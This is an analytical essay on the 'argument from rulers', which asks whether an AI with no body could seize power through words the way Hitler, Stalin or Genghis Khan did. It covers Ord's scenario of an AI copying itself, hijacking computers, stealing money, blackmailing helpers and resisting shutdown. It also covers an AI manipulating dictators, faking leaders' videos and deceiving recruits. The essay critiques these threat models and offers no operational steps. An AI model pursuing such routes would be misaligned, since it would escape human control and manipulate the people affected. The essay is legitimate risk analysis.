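# The argument that conquerors and dictators ruled by words, and what it shows about AI

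## What the argument says and who makes it

Some researchers and writers fear a takeover, in which an AI system gains control over human affairs against people's wishes. Sceptics object that unless somebody builds robots for it, an AI can only produce words, pictures and sounds, and it is hard to see how it could overpower anyone with those. The argument from rulers is a reply to this objection. Writers who use it say that Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did not conquer or govern by their own physical strength either, but by talking to people who marched and shot for them. These writers conclude that an AI that could talk as well as those rulers could get as far without a body.

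People who make this argument usually have in mind a hypothetical AI, a superintelligence. In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Andy Fitch worked from a definition of superintelligence as a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". Those domains include persuasion, bargaining and reading people's moods as well as mathematics and engineering, so a machine that was brilliant at physics but very bad with people would not meet the definition.

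### Ord's two uses of the three rulers

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, makes the argument in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on the risks that could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. He first argues that a machine more capable than people, built to maximise some reward, would have reason to resist shutdown, gather resources, and hide both intentions until nobody could stop it. He then considers how it would win. Ord thinks Hollywood and the media have led people to believe it would need robots, which he calls a "major misconception". He argues that the most damaging people in history were not the physically strongest. In his account, Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan each came to rule a huge territory with unchecked power because they talked millions of people into doing the fighting for them.

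In his history, Ord says the rulers "convince" people, but in his conclusion the AI has only to "entice or coerce" them, which covers more. An AI that pays a man to plug in a cable, or threatens to publish his messages unless he does, has not convinced him of anything and does not need Hitler's gift for persuasion. It does need money or leverage over someone, and Ord describes how it might get them. In his illustration, the AI gets onto the internet, hides thousands of copies of itself on insecure computers, and takes over millions more machines to form a botnet (a network of hijacked computers). It uses the botnet to empty bank accounts, and uses the stolen money, blackmail and propaganda to acquire human helpers. By then, he writes, it would have about the power of a well-funded criminal underworld, and human hackers and criminals have already done each of these things over the internet.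 He admits that the step from criminal power to world power is more speculative. The AI might multiply into billions of copies, improve its own intelligence, invent new weapons, manipulate the leaders of major powers, or have the people under its control cripple everyone else with weapons of mass destruction.

Ord then uses the three rulers again, this time to argue that one agent can go from the power of a single individual to a substantial fraction of all the power in the world. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did it with human-level intelligence, he says, and humanity as a whole did something similar when it grew from a minor species of fewer than a million into one that controls the planet's future. He concludes that people should assume far more intelligent entities could do it too, especially ones that could keep backups and turn captured money or computers directly into more copies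 of themselves.

These two uses can fail separately. If words were enough for these men to rule, robots are unnecessary, and that would be true even if all three had inherited thrones. How far they rose depends on where they started and finished, and would be the same if they had risen by force. Evidence that Stalin took over an existing party and state shows that he rose less far than the argument suggests. Whether it also shows that words are not enough depends on why people obeyed his words.

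The power these rulers reached is easier to measure than their starting point, though even that measure is imperfect. According to *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, from 80,000 Hours, the Soviet Union covered 22 million square kilometres, 16 per cent of the world's land, and the Mongol Empire at its height held 100 million people, about a quarter of humanity. But the Mongol Empire reached that height under Kublai Khan, Genghis's grandson, so part of the total belongs to heirs and generals who kept conquering after Genghis died. Ord asks only whether a plausible pathway exists. Three successes are enough to show that, but they don't show how many others tried and failed.

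### Alexander's lower bound

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, had made the case four years earlier using only Hitler as his example. His *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) answers a doubter's questions, one of which points out that lions would tear apart a lone human who had no materials to build anything with, and asks why humans should fear a lone superintelligence. Alexander answers that the superintelligence would have all of human civilisation to work with, including people. He thinks readers go wrong when they picture AIs as nerds who are good with technology but clueless in company. Persuasion is a different skill from proving theorems, he argues, but a mind far beyond ours might well have it too. Hitler used his oratory and his grasp of people's "darkest prejudices" to take over a continent, and Alexander asks why a superintelligence would do worse than someone far less skilled.

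A few lines later, Alexander generalizes the point, arguing that if Hitler is a lower bound on the harm superintelligent persuaders could do, then Satoshi Nakamoto, the inventor of Bitcoin, is a lower bound for superintelligent programmers with internet access. Nakamoto posted a design to a cryptography forum and, by Alexander's account, made a multibillion-dollar fortune from that post. This is the better of his two examples for a machine without a body, because people could take up Bitcoin without meeting its inventor or knowing who it was. But it is an example of getting rich without commanding anyone.

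The lower-bound argument, then, is the inference that what a human has done, a more capable AI could do at least as well. It works like a weightlifting record. If one man has lifted 200 kilos, a stronger man can lift at least 200, and nobody needs to know how much stronger he is. The inference is sound as long as everything else stays the same. Suppose that the power someone gains depends on skill, *s*, and on circumstances, *c*, so that power = *f*(*s*, *c*), and suppose that more skill never hurts. An AI with greater skill, *s′* > *s*, then gets at least as far as Hitler did in Hitler's circumstances:

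*f*(*s′*, *c*) ≥ *f*(*s*, *c*)

Its circumstances, *c′*, would be different, though. Hitler's included a body, a party, a country in crisis and a state he could take over. An AI would have no body, but it could do things Hitler couldn't, such as hold a million conversations at once. Nothing follows about *f*(*s′*, *c′*) until somebody shows that the AI's circumstances are no worse overall than Hitler's, and much of the dispute over the argument from rulers is about whether that is true.

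### Harari and Hinton

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari reaches a similar conclusion while saying little about individual rulers. In a 2023 essay for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, he wrote that older fears of AI had focused on machines that would kill, enslave or replace people by physical means. He saw the new danger in tools that generate language, the "operating system of our civilisation". In a talk the same year, *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, he raised the objection that robots could not take over the physical world if they could not move around in it. He replied that prophets, poets and politicians have used stories to control people for thousands of years, and that an AI with their command of language would not have to send killer robots because it could "get humans to pull the trigger".

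Harari also discussed intimacy, which Ord's passage does not. An AI needs no feelings of its own to make people attached to it, he said, and it could form such attachments with hundreds of millions of people. His example was Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and who lost his job over it. This is far from commanding an army, but Lemoine accepted a real loss on behalf of a program that could only produce text.

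Harari sets out the theory behind this in his book *Nexus* (2024). Humans cooperate in very large numbers because they believe the same stories, he told *Noema* in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*. Even the most brilliant physicist cannot build an atom bomb alone. She needs miners, engineers and farmers, and some shared story has to make them all want to take part. So the people who know physics usually take their orders from people who know ideology, as in Iran or the Soviet Union. In another talk, which The Singju Post transcribed, Harari added Nazi Germany, where the orders came from Hitler and Himmler. He made the same point at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). Engineers can make weapons and soldiers can use them, he said, but anyone who wants an army must first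 use words to convince thousands of strangers to cooperate.

This is a claim about whole societies, so it supports the argument from rulers less than it first seems to. A shared story may well hold an army together without putting the storyteller in command. Harari's example in *Noema* is Jesus, a minor figure in his lifetime whom perhaps a few thousand people had met or heard of. After his death, other people created most of the story and image that later united billions. This is good evidence that a story can move people who never met its hero, but poor evidence that words bring power to the speaker. The physicists are also an awkward example, because the Soviet ideologues who gave them orders had a state and its police behind them.

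When Harari discusses the single ruler, he compares the AI to a courtier. Roman emperors had much less to fear from democratic revolutions than from generals, wives and cousins, and every sultan's court had concubines and eunuchs who knew how to manipulate a paranoid man. Whoever controls the ruler controls the empire, and Harari thinks an AI would easily learn how to do this. In a line from the book quoted in SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus*, he calls dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield". An AI that took this route would not need a mass following, only the right human proxy, meaning a person through whom it acts.

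Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, gives a more recent example. In May 2023, just after announcing that he was leaving Google, he said that AIs that cannot pull levers themselves can get people to pull them. As Sara Brown reported in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, he added that a good manipulator can "invade a building in Washington without ever going there". In a 2025 episode of the One Decision podcast, *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop*, he identified the manipulator as Donald Trump and the building as the Capitol, and said that a superintelligence would be able to wipe people out "just by talking to us". The example is a poor test of words alone, because Trump was the sitting president, he had addressed a crowd in person near the White House earlier on the day of the invasion, and the invasion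 did not keep him in office.

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers sets the argument out premise by premise. Put together, it needs five claims:

1. The rulers did not do the physical work of conquest and government themselves.
2. They got other people to do it by means of words.
3. The words won them their power, and did not merely transmit power they already had.
4. An AI can produce such words.
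5. People would respond to the AI's words as they did to the rulers'.

If all five hold, an AI that can only communicate could gain power as the rulers did.

The first claim is little disputed. Genghis Khan fought in his early wars, but no man defeats an empire by himself. The second is easy to accept for speeches but harder for terror. "Do this or be shot" is a threat made in words, but its force comes from the man with the rifle, whom somebody first had to persuade, pay or frighten. How far people obeyed the three men out of belief, and how far out of fear or for plunder, is a question about the history of their careers.

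The argument depends most on its third claim. A general uses only words to order a division to advance, but the division obeys because of his rank and would ignore the same order from a stranger. Critics who say that the rulers took over existing organisations dispute this claim. On their account, a ruler's words travelled down a chain of command that somebody else had built, with tiers of people passing each order on to those who carried it out. Even if they are right, an AI might borrow such power by steering the man at the top, as Harari suggests, or by impersonating him, since Harari's 2023 list of AI abilities already included faking voices. But the AI would then be relying on somebody else's power, and the three rulers would no longer be much of a precedent for it.

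Experiments can test the fourth claim fairly directly by measuring how well AI systems persuade people and recruit them to do things. The dispute over presence, the effect a leader has by being physically with followers, concerns the fifth claim. A speech could match Hitler's best word for word and still fail to move listeners because they see it on a screen or know that a machine wrote it. Cases where people obeyed a leader who was far away, or whom they never met, are also relevant to this claim.

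Another objection is compatible with all five claims. For each ruler who rose this way, many others may have tried much the same thing and failed, and the successful ones may owe their success to circumstances that could easily have been otherwise. An AI could still take power by talking if this is true. But Ord's second use of the rulers is as people who climbed from almost nothing to a large share of the world, and they would then be examples of luck. Greater skill might improve an AI's odds, and so might more attempts. Ord's AI, with thousands of backup copies in hiding, could at least survive a failed attempt, which would-be dictators often do not.

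## The case that words were enough

Genghis Khan had no radio, and most of the people who fought for him must never have heard him speak. If he conquered by words, what he said to a few people must somehow have led millions to act. Delegation explains most of this, and what followers expect of one another explains much of the rest.

### How an order multiplies

Suppose a ruler gives an order to 10 people, each of them gives it to 10 more, and so on. The second tier has 100 people and the seventh has 10 million. The seven tiers together have about 11.1 million people, although the ruler has spoken to only 10. If each briefing takes an hour, everyone has the order within seven hours.

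This assumes that everybody obeys. Suppose instead that each person obeys the one above him with probability *p*, and that anyone who disobeys doesn't pass the order on. Someone in the seventh tier then acts only if he and the six people between him and the ruler all obey, which happens with probability *p*⁷.

| Chance that each person obeys | Share of the seventh tier that acts | People who act in all seven tiers |
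|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 98,000 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 2.4 million |
| 0.9 | 48% | 5.4 million |
| 0.99 | 93% | 10.4 million |

Even if nine people in ten at every level of an organisation do as they are told, more than half of the bottom tier will not act on an order that passes down a long enough chain of command. So the ruler's main task is to keep the people in that chain loyal. He can leave the fighting, and most of the talking, to others.

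He also gets far more for his effort near the top. If one of his ten lieutenants refuses, he loses that man and the 1.1 million people below him, whereas a refusal in the seventh tier loses him one person. If everyone obeys with probability 0.9, 48 per cent of the bottom tier acts. Making sure that the ten lieutenants obey raises this to 53 per cent, or about 530,000 more people. To get the same gain at the bottom, he would have to make sure of all 10 million people there. Making sure of the top three tiers, 1,110 people, would raise the share to 66 per cent.

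The French judge Étienne de la Boétie described the same pyramid with different numbers in *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a student in the early 1550s. Five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, six thousand hold offices under the six hundred, and millions are tied to the tyrant through them. He thought that guards and weapons were mostly for show, and claimed that more Roman emperors had been killed by their own archers than saved by their guards. In his account, the pyramid holds together because each man puts up with the one above in exchange for the chance to rob those below.

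Even when everyone in a chain of command is loyal, orders can fail because people misunderstand them. Econlib's *Inside Leviathan* recounts how the economist Gordon Tullock compared a bureaucracy to a game of "whispering down the lane" and argued that the error in a message grows exponentially with the number of people who pass it on. If each tier passes on 95 per cent of an order intact, about 70 per cent is left after seven tiers. A ruler therefore does better with short, simple orders and has reason to want fewer tiers.

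This lets one person's words move an army, but the calculation assumes that the tiers already exist. Someone had to recruit those ten lieutenants and give them a reason to listen.

### Why each follower obeys

Fear can explain why people obey a dictator, but the armed men who enforce his orders need a reason to obey too. The philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed always have more force than their governors, so rulers can rely only on opinion. A Roman emperor might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to lead his own guards "like men, by their opinion". A tyrant can overpower few people by himself. Those who fear him are afraid of what others would do on his behalf, so his power rests on what his subjects believe about one another.

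The political scientist Henry Farrell applies this argument to modern authoritarians in *Absolute power can be a terrible weakness*. He quotes the political theorist Russell Hardin, who quotes a lawyer's remark that no state could enforce all its rules at gunpoint, because there would be too few soldiers and police to hold the guns and they would eventually have to sleep. Even violence requires some willing cooperation among the people who commit it.

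In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out how much can depend on such expectations. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, restate his example, which was about riots but fits a mutiny just as well. Suppose 100 soldiers have orders to fire on a crowd, and each will refuse once a certain number of the others have refused. That number is his threshold. One soldier has a threshold of 0 and refuses whatever the others do. The next has a threshold of 1, the next 2, and so on up to 99. The first refusal brings the second, those two bring the third, and soon all 100 have refused.

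If the soldier whose threshold is 1 is replaced by one whose threshold is 2, the first man still refuses, but nobody is willing to be second, and the other 99 fire. The average soldier is almost as unhappy as in the first barracks. An officer who understood this could prevent the mass refusal by finding one man and promoting him or posting him somewhere else, without having to make all 100 like him.

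Real regimes are unlikely to be this easy to steer. Granovetter's soldiers always act exactly on their thresholds, but Macy and Evtushenko simulated people who only tend to. In one setting of their model, a person's chance of acting rises gradually around his threshold, so someone who needs to see two others act has about a 45 per cent chance of joining when only one has. With a little of this randomness, one missing person no longer stops the cascade, and the outcome depends more on how strongly the group as a whole wants to act. This effect grows with the size of the group. They suggest that it may help explain surprises such as the fall of the Soviet Union, where a movement started although nobody seemed ready to start it. A ruler who survives only by removing the right individuals may therefore still fall.

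The same logic keeps a hated ruler in place. *Power Lies Trembling*, a review essay on the political scientist Naunihal Singh's study of coups in Ghana, describes officers who want above all to be on the winning side. If every officer expects the others to stand by the dictator, each does best to stand by him too, even when all of them would like him gone. A plotter has to change what the officers expect of one another, which he can do without changing anyone's opinion of the dictator. He might open a meeting of generals with a few confident statements of support for the coup and then ask whether anyone objects. If nobody dares to speak first, everyone leaves believing that everyone else agreed.

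In Singh's account, plotters' announcement that they have already won can work even if no listener believes it, as long as each listener thinks the others might. So speech could win power without great oratory. A machine whose speeches moved no one could still succeed if it were good at working out whom each person was waiting to follow.

Hume's essay also poses a problem for the argument from rulers. He thought that fear, affection and hope of reward could strengthen a ruler's authority but could not create it. People look to friends and acquaintances for favours, he wrote, so large numbers of them would never look to the same stranger unless he already had some claim to office or some hold on public opinion. Similarly, a wise and virtuous man without a "public character" would have little influence beyond a narrow circle. On this view, words can quickly bring power to someone whom people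 already see as a possible ruler, but they bring almost none to anyone else. An AI would first have to be seen as a possible ruler, or speak through a human who was.

### The strongest man among the Mongols

The idea that a ruler needs physical strength is easier to refute. The *Secret History of the Mongols*, a Mongol chronicle written in the decades after Genghis Khan's death, describes a wrestler named Büri Bökö, the strongest man of his people. He was Genghis's kinsman but had sided with a rival branch of the family, and at a feast he had cut open the shoulder of Genghis's half-brother Belgütei with a sword.

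After Genghis had crushed the rival branch, he told the two men to wrestle. Büri Bökö could normally throw Belgütei with one hand and one foot, but this time he let himself fall. Belgütei climbed on top of him and looked at Genghis, who bit his lower lip. Belgütei understood the signal, gripped the wrestler by the collar, put a knee in his back and broke his spine. As he died, Büri Bökö said he had fallen on purpose because he was afraid of the khan, and that Belgütei could never have beaten him.

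The chronicler was writing long afterwards and may have invented the details, but the story hardly flatters Genghis, and it closely fits Hume's account. Büri Bökö feared what Genghis's men would do if he beat Genghis, not Genghis's own strength. Even the strongest wrestler in the country can perhaps beat three men at once, and every ruler has had more enemies than that. In another essay, *Of the Original Contract*, Hume observed that people are so nearly equal in bodily strength that only their own consent could first have brought them under anyone's authority.

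Still, Genghis was already a khan when he bit his lip. The story is good evidence that strength can't replace followers, but we can't learn much from it about how a man without followers gets them.

Hume said in the same passage that people are also nearly equal in their mental powers until education sets them apart. A superintelligence's mental powers would far exceed any person's. Nobody is strong enough to rule by bodily strength because human bodies differ so little. If human minds also differ little, the history of human rulers may understate how much power a much better mind could gain.

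### Why an AI might be good at this

Alexander complained that people picture AIs as nerds. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of research on AI risk, had made a similar complaint in his essay *The Power of Intelligence* (2007). People who say that success takes more than intelligence talk "as if charisma resided in the kidneys", he wrote. He thought people should picture intelligence by comparing humans with other animals, not by imagining a chess grandmaster who can't get a date. Early humans had no claws, armour or venom, only soft hands too weak to break a tree, but their descendants walked on the moon and invented money and guns. Because intelligence produced guns, he thought it was a mistake to say that intelligence is no match for one.

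The essay makes it hard to see persuasion as magic that only humans have. If charm comes from what a brain does, a machine might have it too. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* adds the example of charming sociopaths, who win friends and followers without ordinary human emotions. Harari thinks an AI could do the same.

But the essay compares species, and the argument from rulers is about individuals. Humans dominate lions because millions of humans have cooperated over thousands of years. *Intelligence as privilege escalation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws this distinction and asks what makes an individual powerful in a world that already has markets and governments. It agrees, with some reservations, that much of what we call charm is a kind of social intelligence. The reservations matter because not everything that happens in a brain is intelligence. Height and a good voice also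 help a politician, as does the audience's wish to admire someone. Yudkowsky's argument gives good reason to expect that an AI could learn what to say, but less reason to expect that people would accept it from an AI.

Unlike any orator so far, an AI could also hold a separate conversation with each person, remember what they had said last time, and choose its arguments to suit them. Hitler had to give the same speech to everybody in the hall, and what thrilled one listener might have put off another. One person talking day and night would need about 285 years to spend fifteen minutes with each of 10 million people, but 100,000 copies of an AI could do it in 25 hours.

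A ruler who can brief only ten people at a time needs seven tiers to reach 10 million. An AI that could brief all 10 million directly would need only one. If each person obeyed with probability 0.9, nine million would act instead of 4.8 million. There would also be no intermediaries to garble or withhold the order. An AI that kept the tiers could still talk to people at every level, and would quickly find out which officers had stopped passing orders on.

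People in a chain of command obey partly because a superior is standing over them. A stranger's message on a phone has no such backing, so the 0.9 obedience rate would surely fall. The AI would do better in the bottom tier than the seven-tier chain only if more than 48 per cent of the people it wrote to obeyed, and it is hard to think of any mass appeal that got half of a population of strangers to make a real sacrifice. But an AI might not need half, because if one person in a hundred agreed, it would have 100,000 helpers.

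Private conversations are also a poor way to create the shared expectations that keep followers in line. A soldier at a rally can see that thousands of others have heard the same words, while someone who talks to an AI alone knows only what it told him. The AI could tell each person that the others had already agreed, and for a while this might work better than any speech, because it could look for the soldier whose threshold was 1 and talk only to him. But people talk to each other, and only a few of them would need to do so to discover that the AI had told each of them a different story. Researchers have measured how well today's systems persuade in conversation, and the results bear on these guesses.

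### Followers who supply the force

A sceptic may grant all this and still object that soldiers did the conquering. The sceptic says that the German army, rather than Hitler's words, took territory, and that an AI has no army.

The argument from rulers allows that people may obey out of self-interest or fear, and Ord asks only that an AI "entice or coerce" people into doing its physical work. A chain of command can hold whatever each person's reason for obeying. One man may believe in the cause, the next may want a promotion, and a third may be afraid for his family. De la Boétie thought that when a tyrant grants enough favours, large and small, almost as many people come to gain from the tyranny as would prefer to be free.

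Enticement also avoids part of Hume's difficulty. A stranger who promises offices and estates has to look like a future ruler before anyone will listen, but one who pays cash does not, because people can trust the money without trusting him. Blackmail doesn't require authority either, only compromising documents and somewhere to publish them. So Ord's AI could use its stolen money to hire its first helpers even if nobody thought of it as a leader.

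These helpers would be worse than a ruler's followers. Someone working for cash has no reason to recruit ten more people, and someone being blackmailed wants to get free and may go to the police. Helpers can also stop supplying force. Soldiers seldom do this to a dictator because each expects the others to keep obeying, but hired strangers who don't know of one another have no such expectation.

Larger rewards are harder to promise credibly, a problem Farrell describes in human autocrats. An aspiring ruler has to convince his allies that he will share the plunder and not turn on them afterwards. The closer he gets to absolute power, the more he can promise and the less reason anyone has to believe him, since nobody could make him keep his word. The problem would be worse for an AI whose allies knew that it would be far more powerful than they were once it had won. It could first build a reputation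 by keeping thousands of small bargains, but that would be weak evidence of what it would do when it no longer needed anyone. A hired hacker can ask for his money in advance, but a general whom an AI asks to betray his government wants a place in the next one, and he has only the AI's word that he will get it.

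## The case that a leader needs a body and personal presence

A human plotter who asks a general to betray his government can rely on more than words. The two may have served together, the general can watch the plotter's face as he talks, and if the coup fails they will probably both die. An AI could use the same words but would have none of these advantages. Some critics think the argument from rulers fails for this reason. They hold that people followed Hitler or Genghis Khan because of the man himself, and would not do as much for a program that spoke just as well.

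### Fodor's objection to Ord

James Fodor, a student from Melbourne and an organiser in the effective altruism movement, has made this objection twice. In *Critical review of 'The Precipice'* (2020), he remarked that none of Ord's three rulers was among the greatest minds of his generation. He thought Genghis Khan rose by military leadership, Stalin by administration and scheming, and Hitler by oratory and scheming, and that all three used these talents to capture existing power structures. You could call such talents intelligence in a very broad sense, but he doubted that an AI would have them just because it was very intelligent. He thought an AI without a body would find them especially hard to acquire, and he could not see how it would inspire the loyalty and fear those rulers relied on.

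In a 2022 essay on AI takeover, Fodor argued that people followed conquerors and dictators for their personal presence, oratory, skill with people, and record of prowess and achievement. He thought an AI communicating by text or video would struggle to inspire the same conviction. It could still bribe and threaten, but he argued that successful leaders have not mainly won obedience that way. Governments could also freeze the AI's money and blockade any territory it held. Even Vladimir Putin, whose power an AI could match only with great effort, has trouble imposing his will on his neighbours and his own people.

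The objection that a leader needs a body is weakest on fear. People who fear a ruler, as Büri Bökö feared Genghis, fear what his followers will do. A body therefore matters to fear only if it helps a leader win the loyalty of those followers.

In a comment on the 2020 review, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah wrote that he saw no reason why an AI could not have a social life through a laptop screen, as everybody else was doing during the Covid pandemic. This is a fair reply to the claim that social life requires people to be in the same room. But most people on those calls already knew each other, and they assumed that the face on the screen belonged to somebody with a past and a home. The pandemic is good evidence that human relationships can survive on a screen, and some even began there. It is much weaker evidence about how people would treat a stranger who they knew had no body.

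### Weber on charisma

In *Economy and Society* (1922), the German sociologist Max Weber distinguished three reasons why people accept someone's right to command them. They may believe in the rules that gave the leader his office, in long-standing custom, or in the leader himself. Weber called the last of these charisma, which rests on followers' belief in the leader's exceptional personal qualities. An AI that started from nothing would have no office and no custom behind it, so it would need charisma if it wanted people to obey willingly, and not just for pay or out of fear.

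Both sides can use Weber's definition of charisma. He held that a leader's exceptional qualities need not be real, as long as his followers believe in them. He put Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, in the same category as great prophets and heroes while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler. By this definition, a program could have charisma without a body if enough people thought it extraordinary, and they might have better grounds for thinking so than the followers of most prophets.

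But Weber also thought that charisma needs constant proof. A prophet has to work miracles, a warlord has to do heroic deeds, and a leader who stops benefiting his followers soon loses them. An AI could meet part of this test by giving each follower good advice at any hour about his illness, debts or marriage, which no prophet has done. Still, people trust a good doctor without being willing to die for her. A warlord's deeds also prove that he will risk his own life.

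### A leader who can be hurt

The Greek historian Arrian tells how Alexander the Great led his army through the Gedrosian desert, in what is now Pakistan and Iran. Some soldiers found a little water and brought it to him in a helmet. Alexander was thirsty too, so when he poured it on the ground in front of everyone, the whole army took as much heart, according to Arrian, as if each man had drunk it.

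A simple calculation explains why such gestures persuade people when speeches don't. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a would-be leader really means to stand by his men. Every sincere leader will say that he does, and so will every liar, so hearing it leaves the officer at 30 per cent. Now suppose that every sincere leader would go to the front with his men but only one liar in ten would dare to. If the officer sees him there, the chance that he is sincere becomes

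0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

Going to the front is persuasive because it is dangerous. If it were safe, all the liars would go too, and the officer would be back at 30 per cent.

The backup copies that give Ord's AI an advantage become a handicap here. An AI with thousands of copies risks almost nothing when it joins a conspiracy, while a human leader visibly has only one body to lose. If the coup fails, the AI's human allies can be executed while another copy tries again somewhere else, and the allies can work this out beforehand. The AI could try to put something at stake, for instance by handing its allies a large sum of money or the means to shut it down. But giving up money it had recently stolen would be a small sacrifice, and a shutdown switch proves little unless the allies know that it reaches every copy, which is very hard to check.

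A leader's physical presence in a dangerous place can matter even to people who see it only on a screen. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, President Volodymyr Zelensky filmed himself with his aides on a street in Kyiv to show that he had not fled. Most Ukrainians saw the video on a phone, but its message depended on his being physically in a city under attack.

An AI can also produce voice and video, so it might fake a film like that. It could choose to look like a scarred veteran, and people would accept words from him that they would ignore from a child or a chatbot. Three weeks into the same war, a fake video appeared in which Zelensky told his soldiers to surrender. It was crude, and Zelensky quickly posted a denial. A fake made now would look far better, but the hoaxer was also borrowing the authority of a living man who could contradict him. An AI that invented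 a leader would avoid that problem, but its leader would have no old comrades or neighbours to vouch for him, and his closest followers would sooner or later want to meet him.

How much it matters that a leader can be hurt depends on what he is asking for. Most soldiers in twentieth-century wars took orders from generals stationed well behind the lines. They obeyed because the generals held an office, which is the first of Weber's three reasons. A leader's need for a body that can be hurt is greatest at the start, when he has no office and is asking a few people to risk their lives for him. Even then, sharing their danger is not the only way to win them over. Fodor himself credits Stalin with administration and scheming, and neither requires courage under fire.

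### Supposing that the AI has the trait

Shah also had a more general reply. He suggested that whatever mental property lets an agent dominate the world, even if it isn't intelligence, there is a non-trivial chance that future AI systems will be superhuman at it and could then dominate the world. This reply is appealing because it doesn't require anyone to settle what made Hitler successful. If a critic says it was cunning, or an instinct for other people's grievances, an AI might be better at that too.

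Shah's reply works for traits that are skills, such as a sense of timing or remembering what every officer in a regiment wants. Fodor's 2020 review stresses subtle interpersonal skills that are distinct from intelligence. If those skills are what matter, and a machine can learn them, then Shah has answered Fodor.

Shah's reply depends heavily on the word "mental", however. Suppose that the trait was having been wounded beside one's men. Nobody can be superhuman at that, and an AI cannot do it at all. Someone who thinks that loyalty rests partly on such things denies that the trait is mental, so to them Shah's reply assumes the point in dispute. The reply answers the objection that rulers needed some skill other than intelligence, but not the objection that they needed a body.

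Weber suggests a way to repair the argument. If charisma lies in what followers believe, the AI only needs to make people act as if it had the trait. This claim is weaker than Shah's and more plausible, but it requires the AI either to keep deceiving people who have every reason to investigate, or to find a human who really has the trait and work through him.

Fodor estimated the risk by multiplying four probabilities: that somebody builds an AI better than humans at essentially everything this century (0.5), that it gets the power to dominate the Earth (0.1), that it has a reason to (0.1), and that the result is extinction or lasting domination (0.1). This gives 1 in 2,000, which is 200 times lower than Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, although Fodor warned readers not to take the exact figures seriously. Shah put the second probability at 0.05, for a reason unrelated to bodies. He expected many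 AI systems to exist side by side, so that no single one would be far enough ahead to take over. If a large share of the world's AI systems wanted power and worked together, he put the chance that they could take it at about 95 per cent.

So Shah was, if anything, the more doubtful of the two that one agent could talk its way to the top. Unlike Hitler, an AI would have other AIs among its rivals.

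### Whether a machine could learn to deal with people

Shah's reply depends on a machine being able to learn social skills, which Fodor also questioned in 2022. He wrote that humans learn to handle one another through years of contact, and that many clever and wealthy people never get good at it. He could not see why anyone would build an AI with this ability, or how they would train it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who has since become known for his forecasts of AI progress, commented that future AIs would probably have read the whole internet and chatted with millions of people over several months, and would learn social skills that way.

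Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith make the fullest philosophical case against this argument. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), they argue that for mathematical reasons no AI can equal human intelligence, and they devote a chapter to arguing that machines will not master social interaction. They restate the core of their case in a later paper, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026). Human intelligence, they say, is a product of the whole organism living in a natural and social environment. They call this a complex system because it keeps evolving, depends on its context, and has no fixed range of possible states.

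A learning program looks for a rule *f* that makes its average error on *n* examples small:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here ℓ measures how far the rule's answer to the case *xᵢ* is from the right answer *yᵢ*. The average is a good guide to new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the old ones, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that people and societies never stop producing cases from different distributions. To show that an average over a group can be wrong about its members, they borrow an example from Ole Peters's work on economics. A gambler's wealth is multiplied each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal chances. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 per cent a round, yet almost every gambler loses about 5 per cent a round in the long run.

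Landgrebe and Smith also make a point about the body. Much of what people do rests on unconscious practical intelligence, and they think nobody could ever collect the data to train a machine in it. A speaker who senses that he is losing his audience and changes his tone could not write down how he knew. On their account, months of chatting would not give a machine this intelligence either. Language models, they write in *Intelligence. And what computers still can't do*, capture the most frequent patterns in their training texts and know nothing about the world.

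This objection would defeat the argument from rulers if it were right, but it proves too little. The mathematics shows that a program has no guarantee of doing well on new cases, but a program can do well without one. Human rulers had no guarantee either, and Hitler misjudged the British badly. The two philosophers reply that the human brain can respond sensibly to new situations without preparation and that a machine cannot. That is a prediction about how machines will perform, and the philosophers have a poor record with such predictions. *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), one of their earlier papers, denied that a machine could emulate human conversation. Three years later, Blake Lemoine lost his job at Google after conversations with a chatbot convinced him that it was sentient.

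In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they also concede that a machine can partly emulate a person, as a weather forecast partly emulates the weather. A forecast is useful although it leaves out nearly everything about the sky, and a partial model of a colonel's hopes and fears may likewise be enough to recruit him. Astral Codex Ten's anonymous *Your Book Review* (2023) makes a related criticism of their book's first edition, arguing that the brain does much besides thinking and that nobody knows how many of its processes a machine would have to copy to be intelligent.

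Another of their claims survives these replies better. Landgrebe and Smith say that machines will never have a will or consciousness, and their 2019 paper draws on an older philosophical idea that orders and promises are social acts, which create obligations between people. If they are right on both counts, an AI that tells a general he will be a minister has not promised him anything, because it cannot be under an obligation. A general who believed this would refuse the offer. But the argument protects only people who know they are talking to an AI and have thought about what that means. People often obey forged orders, even though a forged order obliges nobody. Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher, ends *Understanding Sophia?* (2022) with a plea to prevent a "systematic pretense of subjectivity" in artificial systems, which would have little point if the pretense never worked.

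An AI might not need general intelligence to rule. Ragnar Fjelland makes this argument in *Computers will not acquire general intelligence, but may still rule the world*. He recalls Karel Čapek's play about factory robots, in which the few robots more intelligent than the rest organise a rebellion. One of their leaders justifies the killing by telling the humans to "read the history books".

### Ruling through a human proxy

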